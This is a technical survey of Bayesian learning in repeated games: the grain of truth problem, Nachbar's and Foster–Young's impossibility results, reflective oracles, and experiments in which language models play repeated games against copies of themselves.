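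Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that once tit-for-tat is added, the class no longer contains a best response to every belief over it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose δ = 0.9 and a player assigns 70% probability to an opponent who always defects, almost 30% to tit-for-tat and very little to anything else. The player's best plan is to defect in round 1 and, if the opponent cooperated in that round, cooperate from round 2 on, because the opponent is then almost certainly playing tit-for-tat. This plan's expected discounted total is about 15.5 points, against 15.3 for cooperating in round 1 and 10.9 for always defecting. The class does not contain this plan, because none of its strategies opens with a defection and then cooperates.

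### Matching pennies

In each round of matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a point from B if the coins match, and B wins a point from A if they don't. Suppose each player considers only two strategies for the other, always heads and always tails, and thinks them equally likely. The best response is to guess in round 1 and then keep playing whatever beats the action the opponent showed in round 1. This strategy isn't in either player's hypothesis class, because it depends on what the opponent did.

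If both players open with heads, each expects the other to play heads forever, so A stays with heads and B switches to tails. In round 2, A therefore sees an action it had given probability zero, and Bayes' rule no longer determines what it should believe.

We could enlarge the class with strategies that choose an action in response to round 1 and repeat it for the rest of the game. But then the opponent's action in round 2 reveals all its later actions, so the best response depends on round 2 as well. If we add strategies that respond to the first two rounds, the best response also depends on the third, and so on.

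If players expect each other to randomize, they can avoid observations they thought impossible, but their beliefs still won't match how the other actually plays. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, describes two players who are each certain that the other tosses a coin of fixed but unknown bias. With a uniform prior over the bias, a player forecasts 1/2 only after seeing equally many heads and tails. Otherwise the player's best response is to play one side for certain, so neither player is tossing a coin. If both play heads when indifferent, A's first 15 moves are three heads, seven tails and five heads. Each player thinks the other is random, yet always predicting a repeat of the last move would have been right 12 times out of 14 for either player. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

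A larger class doesn't remove the problem. If a player believes that its opponent's strategy looks only at the last k rounds, it should use the whole history to estimate what the opponent tends to do after each sequence of k rounds. The player's own choices then depend on more than the last k rounds, so its strategy falls outside the class it assumed for its opponent. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't both be more powerful than each other. The class of all strategies would include every best response, but, as Wyeth and colleagues observe, it is uncountable and usually admits no useful prior.

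### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the trouble extends beyond these classes. In many repeated games, if players optimize and their beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, each player chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out. His later paper, published in 2005, gives a cleaner and more general version. In it, Nachbar places three conditions on a pair of strategy sets, one for each player, which can be thought of as the strategies that the players consider possible.

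Learnability requires that whenever both players use strategies from these sets, each player's forecasts of the other's next action become arbitrarily accurate, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Consistency requires that, for every ε above zero, each player's set contains a strategy that stays within ε of the best response to the player's beliefs after every history the player considers possible.

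The third condition, which Nachbar calls CS (for caution and symmetry), concerns the diversity of the players' strategy sets. If a set contains a strategy that randomizes, it must also contain a non-random one that picks only actions the first plays with more than some minimum probability. And if one player's set contains a non-random strategy, then for any way of translating that player's actions into the other player's, the other player's set must contain a strategy that plays the translated action in nearly every round. In matching pennies, for example, if A might play some sequence of heads and tails, B might match it and might also do the opposite. Nachbar's reason for the condition is that a prudent player who thinks a strategy possible should also allow for trivial variants of it. CS holds for any class defined by a limit on complexity, such as strategies with a memory of k rounds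 or strategies a computer program can carry out, and also for the class containing only "always heads" and "always tails".

The theorem also depends on two quantities for each player. For player 1, whose payoff is u₁, they are

$$M_1=\max_{a_1}\min_{a_2}u_1(a_1,a_2),\qquad m_1=\min_{\alpha_2}\max_{\alpha_1}u_1(\alpha_1,\alpha_2),$$

where a is a single action and α may be a random choice among actions. M is the most that a player can guarantee itself with one fixed action. The minmax payoff m is the least to which the opponent can hold a player who knows the opponent's probabilities and responds to them. In matching pennies M is −1, because the opponent may always beat a fixed action, and m is 0.

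Nachbar proved that if M is less than m for both players, no beliefs satisfy all three conditions, whatever the discount factor. If we know only that neither player has a weakly dominant action (one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does), the conditions are still incompatible when the discount factor is low enough.

Matching pennies shows why. By CS, for every non-random strategy in A's set, B's set contains a strategy that shows the opposite of A's coin in nearly every round, which Nachbar calls an evil twin. If A played this twin, it would, by learnability, come to predict the twin's moves. A would then expect its strategy to lose almost every round, although it could break even by tossing a fair coin, so the strategy isn't close to optimal after such a history. Randomizing doesn't help, because an optimizing player randomizes only among actions it thinks equally good.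 If a randomizing strategy in A's set were nearly optimal, the non-random one that CS provides would be nearly optimal too.

The grim-trigger example is compatible with the theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is a dominant action and M and m are both 1, so neither version of the theorem applies. The grim-trigger class also doesn't satisfy CS, because it contains a strategy that always defects but none that keeps cooperating against it.

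Nachbar's theorem therefore allows Bayesian learning if we give up diversity. The class can then be richer than a single Nash equilibrium, but Nachbar concludes that the beliefs must include some assumption about equilibrium from the start. That weakens Kalai and Lehrer's theorem as an explanation of how players reach equilibrium. The later paper also shows that the conditions remain incompatible when players only approximately optimize and also randomize, a case the 1997 paper had largely left open.

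### Rational players who can't predict each other

People can disagree about how diverse a player's beliefs ought to be. Foster and Young avoided this question in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) by proving a result that holds for all beliefs and all ways of learning, Bayesian or not, when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs.

They start with a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to every action, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on an interval of width λ. Each player knows that distribution but learns only its own payoffs. The players then optimize exactly, with any discount factors below 1, and base their forecasts on observed actions alone. If λ is small enough, then for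 almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of its forecasts of the other's next-round action probabilities doesn't tend to zero. Play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium either.

The argument is simplest for players with δ = 0, who care only about the current round. Suppose A now gets 1.02 for matching on heads, 0.99 for matching on tails and −1 for a mismatch. A is indifferent only if its forecast of heads is exactly 1.99/4.01, or about 0.49626. Its forecast depends on the public history and not on its own payoffs, which carry no information about B. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so A has only finitely many possible forecasts. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these forecasts makes A indifferent is zero.

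The same is true of B, so both players always choose one side with certainty. If both also predicted well, A would choose the same side as B while B chose the opposite side from A, which is impossible. So in every round, at least one of them must be making a bad forecast.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they may randomize among long-term plans, and because non-random strategies that depend on each other's actions might be predictable some of the time. Foster and Young prove that accurate forecasts would force both players to randomize for many rounds in a row, because otherwise one player could expect a profit that the other, also forecasting well, would not accept. They also prove that the payoffs that make such long randomization optimal have total probability zero. James Jordan had already used the simpler argument in 1993 to show that players with δ = 0 can't learn equilibria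 that require randomizing.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that at least one player in these games lacks a grain of truth, whatever the players' priors. Foster and Young's result for other finite games is weaker. If the random changes to the payoffs are normally distributed, failure has a positive probability, because large enough changes could turn almost any game into something like matching pennies.

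In ordinary matching pennies, the players who mistake each other for coins still approach the equilibrium value of 1/2 in their long-run share of heads, even though their forecasts of individual moves remain poor. A model can therefore predict how often A plays heads and still be useless for playing against A.

### Predicting only the path that occurs

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is too demanding. The condition requires players to forecast accurately whichever strategies they use from the given sets, but Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion only requires them to predict the path of play that results when they all optimize.

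Norman illustrates the difference with a game in which the players want to choose different sides of a coin. Both get 2 points if player 1 plays heads and player 2 plays tails, 1 point if they do the reverse, and nothing if they choose the same side. If player 1's strategy is to always play heads, its evil twin is for player 2 to always play heads too, which keeps both players at zero. A player 2 who predicted heads and wanted points would play tails, so players who optimize and forecast well won't both play heads for long. Nachbar's condition still requires them to be able to learn a long run of heads from both.

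Norman replaces learnability with a condition he calls optimizing learnability, that the players learn to predict the path generated by nearly optimal strategies in their sets. He proves that this condition and consistency together are enough for play to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium eventually. An evil twin now makes trouble only if hurting its opponent is also in its own interest, and Norman calls such a player an "evil genius". The relevant quantity for player 1 is

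$$M_1^*=\max_{a_1}\ \min_{a_2\in BR_2(a_1)}u_1(a_1,a_2),$$

where BR₂(a₁) is the set of player 2's best responses to a₁ in a single round. M* is thus the most that a player can get from a fixed action if the opponent, who knows the action, picks whichever of its own best responses is worst for the player. Games in which M* is less than m for both players are called MM* games. The table compares the three games, and in each of them both players have the same values.

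| Game | M | m | M* | Nachbar's condition, M < m | Norman's MM*, M* < m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| Norman's game | 0 | 2/3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |

In MM* games, the impossibility still holds if both discount factors are below some threshold. For a small enough ε, no beliefs can then satisfy all three conditions at once: near-optimal strategies within the sets, diversity, and accurate forecasts of non-random play along the optimizing path. Rock-paper-scissors is another MM* game, but coordination games in general are not. In games with M < m, Norman also proves impossibility at every discount factor if the nearly optimal strategies give every action a positive probability after every history. Any path can then occur, so considering only the paths that do occur makes no difference.

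Outside MM* games, Norman gives a positive example that doesn't need carefully chosen beliefs. Two players choose from the same list of actions, and the single-round equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which they match. Each player has a uniform prior over all strategies with a memory of at most κ rounds. This class satisfies CS, and by Nachbar's theorem it can't contain responses that are nearly optimal after every course of play. But if κ is large enough, it contains strategies that are nearly optimal along the path they generate. The players randomize until they match, then keep playing the matching action. The proof requires the players to know the limit on memory, because a strategy with an unknown limit could always do something new later.

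Norman's reply is convincing for coordination between players who both optimize. It doesn't help against an opponent who makes mistakes or acts against its own interest, and such opponents are a good reason to want diverse beliefs. It also leaves the results of Nachbar and of Foster and Young mostly intact for competitive games like matching pennies. One possible way forward in those games is to drop exact optimization. Norman cites a 2015 result by Yuichi Noguchi, who constructed priors that lead to approximate equilibrium even in games with slightly random payoffs. Noguchi's players vary their actions smoothly and are only nearly optimal, and his result also needs a condition on complexity.

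### Circularity and size

An agent may also be unable to represent its environment because the environment is too big. As an earlier section explained, no feasible predictor can assign the right probabilities to text that lists the factors of huge numbers, but that text doesn't change in response to the predictor. Foster and Young's players do respond to each other, and at least one of them can't learn to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use and however much computation they have.

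Circularity can arise even when the opponent has a short description. Suppose two copies of a program play each other, and the program simulates its opponent and then plays a best response. Each copy could store a complete model of its opponent in a few words, since the opponent is the same program. But the first copy has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that all the players can consult.

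With more memory and computation, an agent can usually better approximate an environment that is hard to model only because it is large. The extra resources don't help in the same way when the environment contains another player who gets them too. If both players go from considering strategies with a memory of 10 rounds to those with a memory of 20, each player's best response can still depend on the whole history, and so fall outside the strategies the other player considers.

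## How do reflective oracles give agents a grain of truth, and does the solution reach real networks?

Two programs that would otherwise simulate each other forever could both make a move if a device gave each one the probabilities of the other's actions. Computer scientists call this kind of imaginary device an oracle. The best-known oracle determines whether a program will ever halt, but it covers only programs that have no access to the oracle. Players who consult an oracle about each other need one that also covers programs that use it. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described such a device and called it a reflective oracle.

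### A program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts

A query to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The program outputs 0 or 1, and it may toss coins and consult the oracle itself. Let O(T, x, p) be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The definition that Leike and colleagues use has two conditions:

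$$P(T^O(x)=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=1,\qquad P(T^O(x)=0)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=0.$$

If T always halts, the second condition means that the oracle answers no whenever the probability that T outputs 1 is below p. If that probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom at the threshold removes a contradiction that arises when a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.

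If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the first condition would require r = 1, but then 1 − r would be 0. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the second would require r = 0, but then 1 − r would be 1. So r must be 1/2, which puts the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly at the threshold, where the oracle is free to randomize. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

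A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's output probabilities without running it. Each query at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so 20 queries locate a probability to within about one in a million, though no number of queries can confirm that it is exactly 1/2.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist by using an extension of the fixed-point theorem that John Nash used to show that games have equilibria. Many different oracles satisfy the definition. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes, no, or yes half the time without contradiction, and the definition doesn't favour any of these answers.

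### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and consider every strategy that a program with access to it can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy.

We can list all these strategies by listing all programs. Without the oracle, the list would include programs that sometimes run forever without picking an action, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The oracle assigns the missing probability, so every program on the list defines a complete strategy. For example, if a program outputs 1 half the time and otherwise never halts, a reflective oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 1/2 to 1.

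Next, give the k-th strategy πₖ on the list a weight wₖ, such as 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the weights sum to one. The mixture

$$\zeta=\sum_k w_k\,\pi_k$$

is a player's belief about an opponent whose strategy is somewhere on the list. With the oracle, a program can calculate the forecasts of every πₖ and therefore those of ζ, to any precision, and can choose actions with these probabilities. So ζ is also on the list. By the ln(1/w) bound, a player who predicts with ζ has a total expected excess log loss of at most about 28 nats against the millionth strategy, however long they play.

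Ordinary computable strategies can't form such a class. A computable mixture over all of them would have to include an opponent that always takes the action to which the mixture assigns lower probability, as in Leike's unpredictable sequence. The mixture would lose at least one bit per round against this opponent, which contradicts the bound.

A program can still be written to defeat ζ. It uses the oracle to check whether ζ gives heads more than half the probability, then plays the opposite. But this program is also on the list, with some weight w. Each round in which ζ's forecast differs from 1/2 adds more than one bit to ζ's log loss relative to the program's, so ζ must forecast exactly 1/2 in all but at most log₂(1/w) rounds on average. With w = 1/1024, that is at most 10 rounds.

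The class must also contain best responses to ζ. Because rewards are bounded and discounted, a program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, ignoring the distant future. But if two actions are equally good, better estimates never settle which one to take. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1\big),$$

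where V is the value of an action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the player chooses heads. If they are worth the same, the oracle may randomize, and either choice is optimal. With more than two actions, the player compares them in pairs.

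A player who uses ζ to predict its opponents therefore has a best response on the list. Each player's beliefs give positive weight to its opponents' best responses on the list, so every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

### Known games and unknown games

Leike and colleagues published the first construction of this kind, but they used a class of environments instead of a class of strategies. Their agents can therefore start without knowing the rules, or even that other players exist.

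They show that a grain of truth isn't enough for such agents to play well. In their version of matching pennies, the winner of each round gets 1 point and the loser gets nothing. Player A repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and B always plays heads, so A wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round, A by always playing heads or B by playing the opposite of A's pattern. But each starts out nearly certain that any departure from its strategy would bring zero reward forever. Neither tries anything else, so neither finds out that it is wrong, even though both gave positive weight to the true environment.

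Their solution is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior weights, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. Sometimes it draws a hypothesis under which a different action is better, so it tests that action. If all the players in a computable game do this, then for any ε above zero, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to one. But a best response here means the best a player can still achieve, so a player whose experiments have led to a permanent loss can count as playing optimally from then on.

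Leike and colleagues claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies immediately in known repeated games, as long as every player knows that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the earlier paper, which two of them also worked on, neither proved this claim nor constructed the class of strategies the theorem needs. They do both and show that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. They also extend the oracle from two output symbols to any finite number, so that actions and observations can have separate alphabets.

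With these additions, Bayesian players in any computable repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round eventually choose heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian player never has a reason to prefer randomizing. The players randomize because heads and tails have exactly the same expected value and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

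### How the construction escapes the impossibility theorems

Nachbar's theorem implies that no beliefs in games like matching pennies can satisfy learnability, consistency and CS together. The oracle class satisfies the first two, and it contains the simple variants of its own strategies that CS requires, including evil twins. But Wyeth and colleagues show that the class violates another part of CS, which requires it to contain a non-random version of every randomizing strategy.

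Their counterexample is a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the t-th program's more likely action and then does the opposite. If the t-th program is non-random, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round t. Every non-random strategy in the class is on the list of programs, so each one eventually takes an action that the counterexample has no chance of taking in that round. Every belief does have a non-random best response, as Leike and colleagues note, but it typically lies outside the class. To follow it, a player would have to recognize exact ties and break them in a fixed way, and the oracle doesn't reveal exact ties.

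Foster and Young's players fail to predict each other because small random changes to their payoffs make exact ties impossible. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their own class is countable, so it can't include players with arbitrary real-valued payoffs. They add that the oracle influences the mixture's exact forecasts enough to create the ties the players need, as it did with a program designed to defeat ζ.

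The two theorems are compatible because a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution is computable with probability zero. Assuming computable payoffs is mild for artificial agents, since a computer can store only computable ones. The more demanding assumption is that the players' forecasts adjust to those payoffs so precisely that their options are exactly tied.

### Agents that predict their own actions

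Even an agent alone in its environment can lack a grain of truth if it predicts its own behaviour. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It learns a model of its own strategy, then chooses the action it estimates to be best, assuming it will follow that model afterwards. Their convergence results assumed that the resulting strategy is among those the model includes. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle class meets this condition.

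Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by giving the agent a single set of hypotheses, called universes, that each describe the agent and its environment together. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about the other players. The true universe includes the agent, so changing the agent's prior can change the universe that the prior has to cover.

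Their main example is a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's action as independent of its own always expects to gain a point by defecting. Now suppose an agent gives probability s to playing against a copy of itself, in which case both cooperate or both defect, with equal probability. With probability 1 − s, each player tosses a fair coin. If the agent learns that it is going to cooperate, it puts the probability that its opponent cooperates at (1 + s)/2. If it learns that it is going to defect, this probability is (1 − s)/2. Its expected payoffs are then

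$$\text{cooperate: }\ 1+s\qquad\qquad\text{defect: }\ 2-s,$$

so it cooperates if s is above 1/2.

This is evidential reasoning, in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't affect what its copy does, so the agent should defect whatever it believes about the copy. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach partly because it allows this kind of cooperation.

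It also changes what a grain of truth implies. In repeated games, they prove that such agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions and the others' are related. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium, in which the strategies are best responses given the real similarities between the agents, requires further conditions. Here too, an agent never tests its beliefs about actions it never takes, so it can keep cooperating because it believes in a similarity that doesn't exist. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion that play approaches a Nash equilibrium therefore depends on both the grain of truth and players treating each other's current actions as independent.

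To construct agents that meet the condition, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to hypotheses about universes. They also prove that an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, exists. This predictor's hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself.

They consider these agents an idealized model of current agents built on foundation models, large pretrained networks such as language models, because these networks also predict actions and observations in one sequence. Another reason they give for evidential reasoning is that foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. But they note that developers typically use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for a policy, and then train that policy on past rewards instead of using the predictor to plan.

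The resemblance helps with self-prediction but much less with predicting others. A language model that samples its next action from its own forecast predicts that action perfectly, by construction, but its forecasts of other agents can still be wrong. Training on rewards can make those forecasts worse, because it changes how the model and its copies behave without directly rewarding accurate forecasts of that behaviour.

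### What would have to carry over to networks

Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, but suggest that practical methods could follow from it because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, though we may never know how close the current guess is. For example, whether a program ever halts is limit-computable. We guess that it won't, run it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but while the program is running, we can't tell whether the guess will change.

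The algorithm builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it answers the first k queries on a list, using probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and checks the answers by running the programs for k steps. If it can't extend its answers consistently, it revises earlier ones. It revises each answer only finitely many times, so the answers converge. At stage 10, there are already more than 10³⁰ possible ways to answer the ten queries.

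No program can calculate, for every query, a deadline by which the answer will be accurate. Such deadlines would make the oracle computable, and a program could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite with certainty. But a network has to act after a fixed amount of computation.

The oracle class contains every strategy that a network could carry out on a computer, but it also contains strategies outside a network's hypothesis class. In a narrow set of games, a network might not need most of the oracle's answers. In matching pennies, for example, it only has to store equal probabilities for heads and tails. For one-shot games in general, however, no known method finds an equilibrium in time that grows only polynomially with the number of actions, and complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists.

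Even when a network can represent the right answer, training may not find it. The convergence theorems are about agents that already have the right prior, and they don't show that gradient descent would produce one. In matching pennies, let A play heads with probability (1 + a)/2 and B with probability (1 + b)/2, so that A's expected payoff is ab and B's is −ab. The equilibrium is a = b = 0. If both players take a step of size η along the slope of their own payoff at the same time, then

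$$a'=a+\eta b,\qquad b'=b-\eta a,\qquad a'^2+b'^2=(1+\eta^2)(a^2+b^2).$$

Every step takes them further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps until one player always chooses the same side. So the existence of a fixed point doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. This doesn't prove that training must fail, because other update rules do converge in this game.

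All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical and find hard to justify for people. Suppose two drivers run the same program, which asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to keep left, then keeps left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. If they consult the same oracle and it gives a definite answer, they keep to the same side. If one driver's oracle answers yes and the other's answers no, both oracles are consistent, but the cars collide. These drivers could learn from the collision, because always keeping right is a simple strategy that both consider. In general, players with different oracles might not be able to learn this way. Any strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, but each oracle gives only a countable class, so one player's strategy can be missing from the other's class.

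Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle could be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Networks trained on much the same text might resemble members of a culture, since they would learn many of the same conventions, such as which side of the road to use. Copies of one base model are closer to parts of a single mind, because they have the same weights and so give the same probabilities in the same context. If one copy knows what another has read, it can predict the other's next action in a single pass, without any regress.

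Similarity can also make prediction cheaper. Let w(π, ν) be an agent's prior weight on a universe in which its own strategy is π and its environment, including the other agents, is ν. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between the two by

$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

The bound on the agent's total prediction loss is lower by S than the bound for an agent that holds the same beliefs about π and about ν but treats them as independent. For instance, describing two unrelated networks, each with 70 billion 16-bit weights, takes up to 2.24 trillion bits in total, but describing two copies of one such network takes half as many, plus a short instruction to run it twice. Meulemans and colleagues warn that the loss bounds are only upper bounds, and that S can be large even when both agents make identical forecasts. Even the reduced bound in this example is too high to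 be useful in practice.

Sharing weights doesn't make the forecasts right, either. Suppose two copies of a model play one round of matching pennies, in which player A wins if the coins match and player B wins if they differ. The model predicts that A will show heads 90% of the time, so the copy playing B shows tails. The copy playing A anticipates this and shows tails too. The forecast about A was wrong, and both copies made it because they share weights. A reflective oracle would have predicted an even chance, since its forecasts have to remain true after the players respond to them. Shared weights can give all the players the same oracle, but training would still have to make that oracle reflective.

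## Do neural agents have a grain of truth about the agents they meet?

Language models play repeated games against each other in experiments, so we can ask whether their beliefs about other players meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. Kang argues that these beliefs can meet the conditions when agents guess the opponent's strategy and respond to that guess. Other researchers have tested networks more directly, by pairing them with people or programs unlike those they encountered in training.

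### Guessing a strategy and responding to it

Kalai and Lehrer's players maximize their expected payoff over all the strategies they think the opponent might have. Kang considers this a poor description of language models, which pick their words partly at random. Kang's agents instead draw one hypothesis about the opponent from their posterior and play a best response to it, as if it were certain. This is close to the Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues used, except that the hypotheses are about the opponent's strategy.

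An agent loses something by ignoring its other hypotheses. Suppose payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p(g) is the posterior weight on strategy g. The agent's expected payoff then falls short of the best it could do, given its whole posterior, by at most

$$1-\sum_g p(g)^2,$$

which is the probability that two independent draws would differ. With weights of 90% and 10% on two strategies, this is 0.18.

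The true loss can be much smaller, because some strategies call for the same response. Let h be the history so far and V(σ | h; g) the expected discounted payoff of continuing with strategy σ against an opponent who plays g. Kang calls g and g′ continuation-payoff equivalent after h if

$$V(\sigma\mid h;g)=V(\sigma\mid h;g')\quad\text{for every }\sigma .$$

Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma either always defects or plays grim trigger and never defects first. Once we have defected, both strategies defect from then on, so it doesn't matter which one we draw. Before anyone has defected, they are very different, because grim trigger cooperates for as long as we do.

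The loss is at most 2β, where β is the posterior weight on strategies not equivalent to the true one. The agent therefore doesn't need to identify the opponent's strategy, as long as β goes to zero along the path that actually occurs.

To guarantee this, Kang assumes that each agent chooses from a finite set of strategies, that the set includes the opponent's true strategy with positive weight, and that the evidence eventually removes all weight from strategies that aren't equivalent to it. The paper also excludes Norman's MM* games, such as matching pennies. Under these assumptions, play along the realized path eventually gets as close as we like to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

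The proof also requires that the agents update by Bayes' rule. Kang cites Falck and colleagues as part of the evidence that language models do this in stable, repeated settings, but Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in the models they tested isn't Bayesian.

### Five games and three decision rules

The experiments use Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, playing against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player loses 5. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to choose the same action but prefer different ones. The other three games are about two brands that can take turns running promotions, a helper whose recipient can work or shirk, and a seller whose buyer can't be sure of the quality.

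Each game runs for at least 200 rounds, then continues after each round with probability 0.75. Kang compares three ways of choosing an action:

- In the direct rule, the model simply names its action, with its usual reasoning switched off.
- In the predict-first rule, the model predicts the opponent's next action and then picks the better reply for that round.
- In the sampling rule, the model names one opponent strategy from a menu. A program then simulates each of the agent's own candidate strategies against it and plays the one with the highest payoff.

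The table gives the percentage of rounds 190 to 200, across 20 runs, in which the players' actions matched an equilibrium. "Any" counts actions that match either an equilibrium of a single round or a cooperative equilibrium. "Target" counts only the cooperative path that the prompt described. Each cell lists the results for the direct, predict-first and sampling rules, in that order.

| Game | Any, payoffs known | Target, payoffs known | Any, payoffs unknown | Target, payoffs unknown |
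|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15.0 / 72.7 |
| Promotions | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
| Helper and recipient | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
| Seller and buyer | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 5.0 / 75.0 |

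The "any" scores are a weak test because they count endless mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as a success. The target scores separate the rules much more clearly. With known payoffs, the sampling rule follows the cooperative path almost perfectly, and the other two never do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the predict-first rule fails even when the model predicts its opponent correctly, because the rule doesn't plan ahead. If the model expects the opponent to cooperate, it defects, since defecting yields 5 in that round and cooperating yields 3.

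That explanation doesn't work for the battle of the sexes, where matching the other player is the best reply within a single round. A model that expected the target action and replied sensibly would play its own part of the target. Since the score was zero, in every counted round at least one of the copies must have made a wrong prediction or replied badly to a correct prediction.

### Did the experiments test the assumption?

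The belief that the theorem requires came from the prompt, which described the cooperative strategy and instructed the model to expect it strongly from the other player. Kang therefore calls this a test of whether agents can carry out a target once they have favourable beliefs. The results don't show that the model would have given the right strategy much weight on its own.

The language model didn't do the planning either, because under the sampling rule it only names a strategy and ordinary code chooses the action. The contrast between 0% and 100% therefore shows the value of attaching a planner to the model. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that off-the-shelf models can reach such equilibria through their own reasoning.

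Kang checks the menu assumption separately, for menus of eight strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the eight are grim trigger, constant defection and six fixed repeating patterns, such as cooperating twice and then defecting once. If the opponent plays grim trigger and both players keep cooperating, the evidence quickly eliminates every other strategy on the menu, because each would have defected by round 4.

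This check assumes a grain of truth, because it includes the opponent's strategy in the set of candidate strategies. It also doesn't exactly match the experiments, where that set could be broader. The experiments' cooperative strategies in the prisoner's dilemma and the game between seller and buyer also differed, because they punished a defection for only three rounds before forgiving it.

The opponent in these experiments is another agent that draws a strategy and responds to it. Kang points out that such an agent still has a fixed strategy in the game theorist's sense, even though its beliefs can change constantly. Once fixed, its prior, way of updating and decision rule determine the probability of each action after every history.

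That is correct, but the resulting strategy also has to be on the menu. With equal weight on the eight strategies, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma opens with cooperation only if it draws grim trigger, which happens with probability 1/8. Its best response to any of the other seven is to defect. Every strategy on the menu prescribes a definite first action, so none of them matches this random opening, and the true opponent is missing from the menu.

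If the prompt makes both copies draw the target strategy every time, their play is indistinguishable from the target along the path that occurs, and their beliefs are accurate enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold. But this case is trivial because the players expect a single equilibrium from the start and have nothing to learn.

Adding the sampling agent to the menu wouldn't solve the problem, because its opponent would then draw from nine strategies and behave differently from the agent we added. A menu that contained its own sampling agent would need a fixed point, much as a reflective oracle does.

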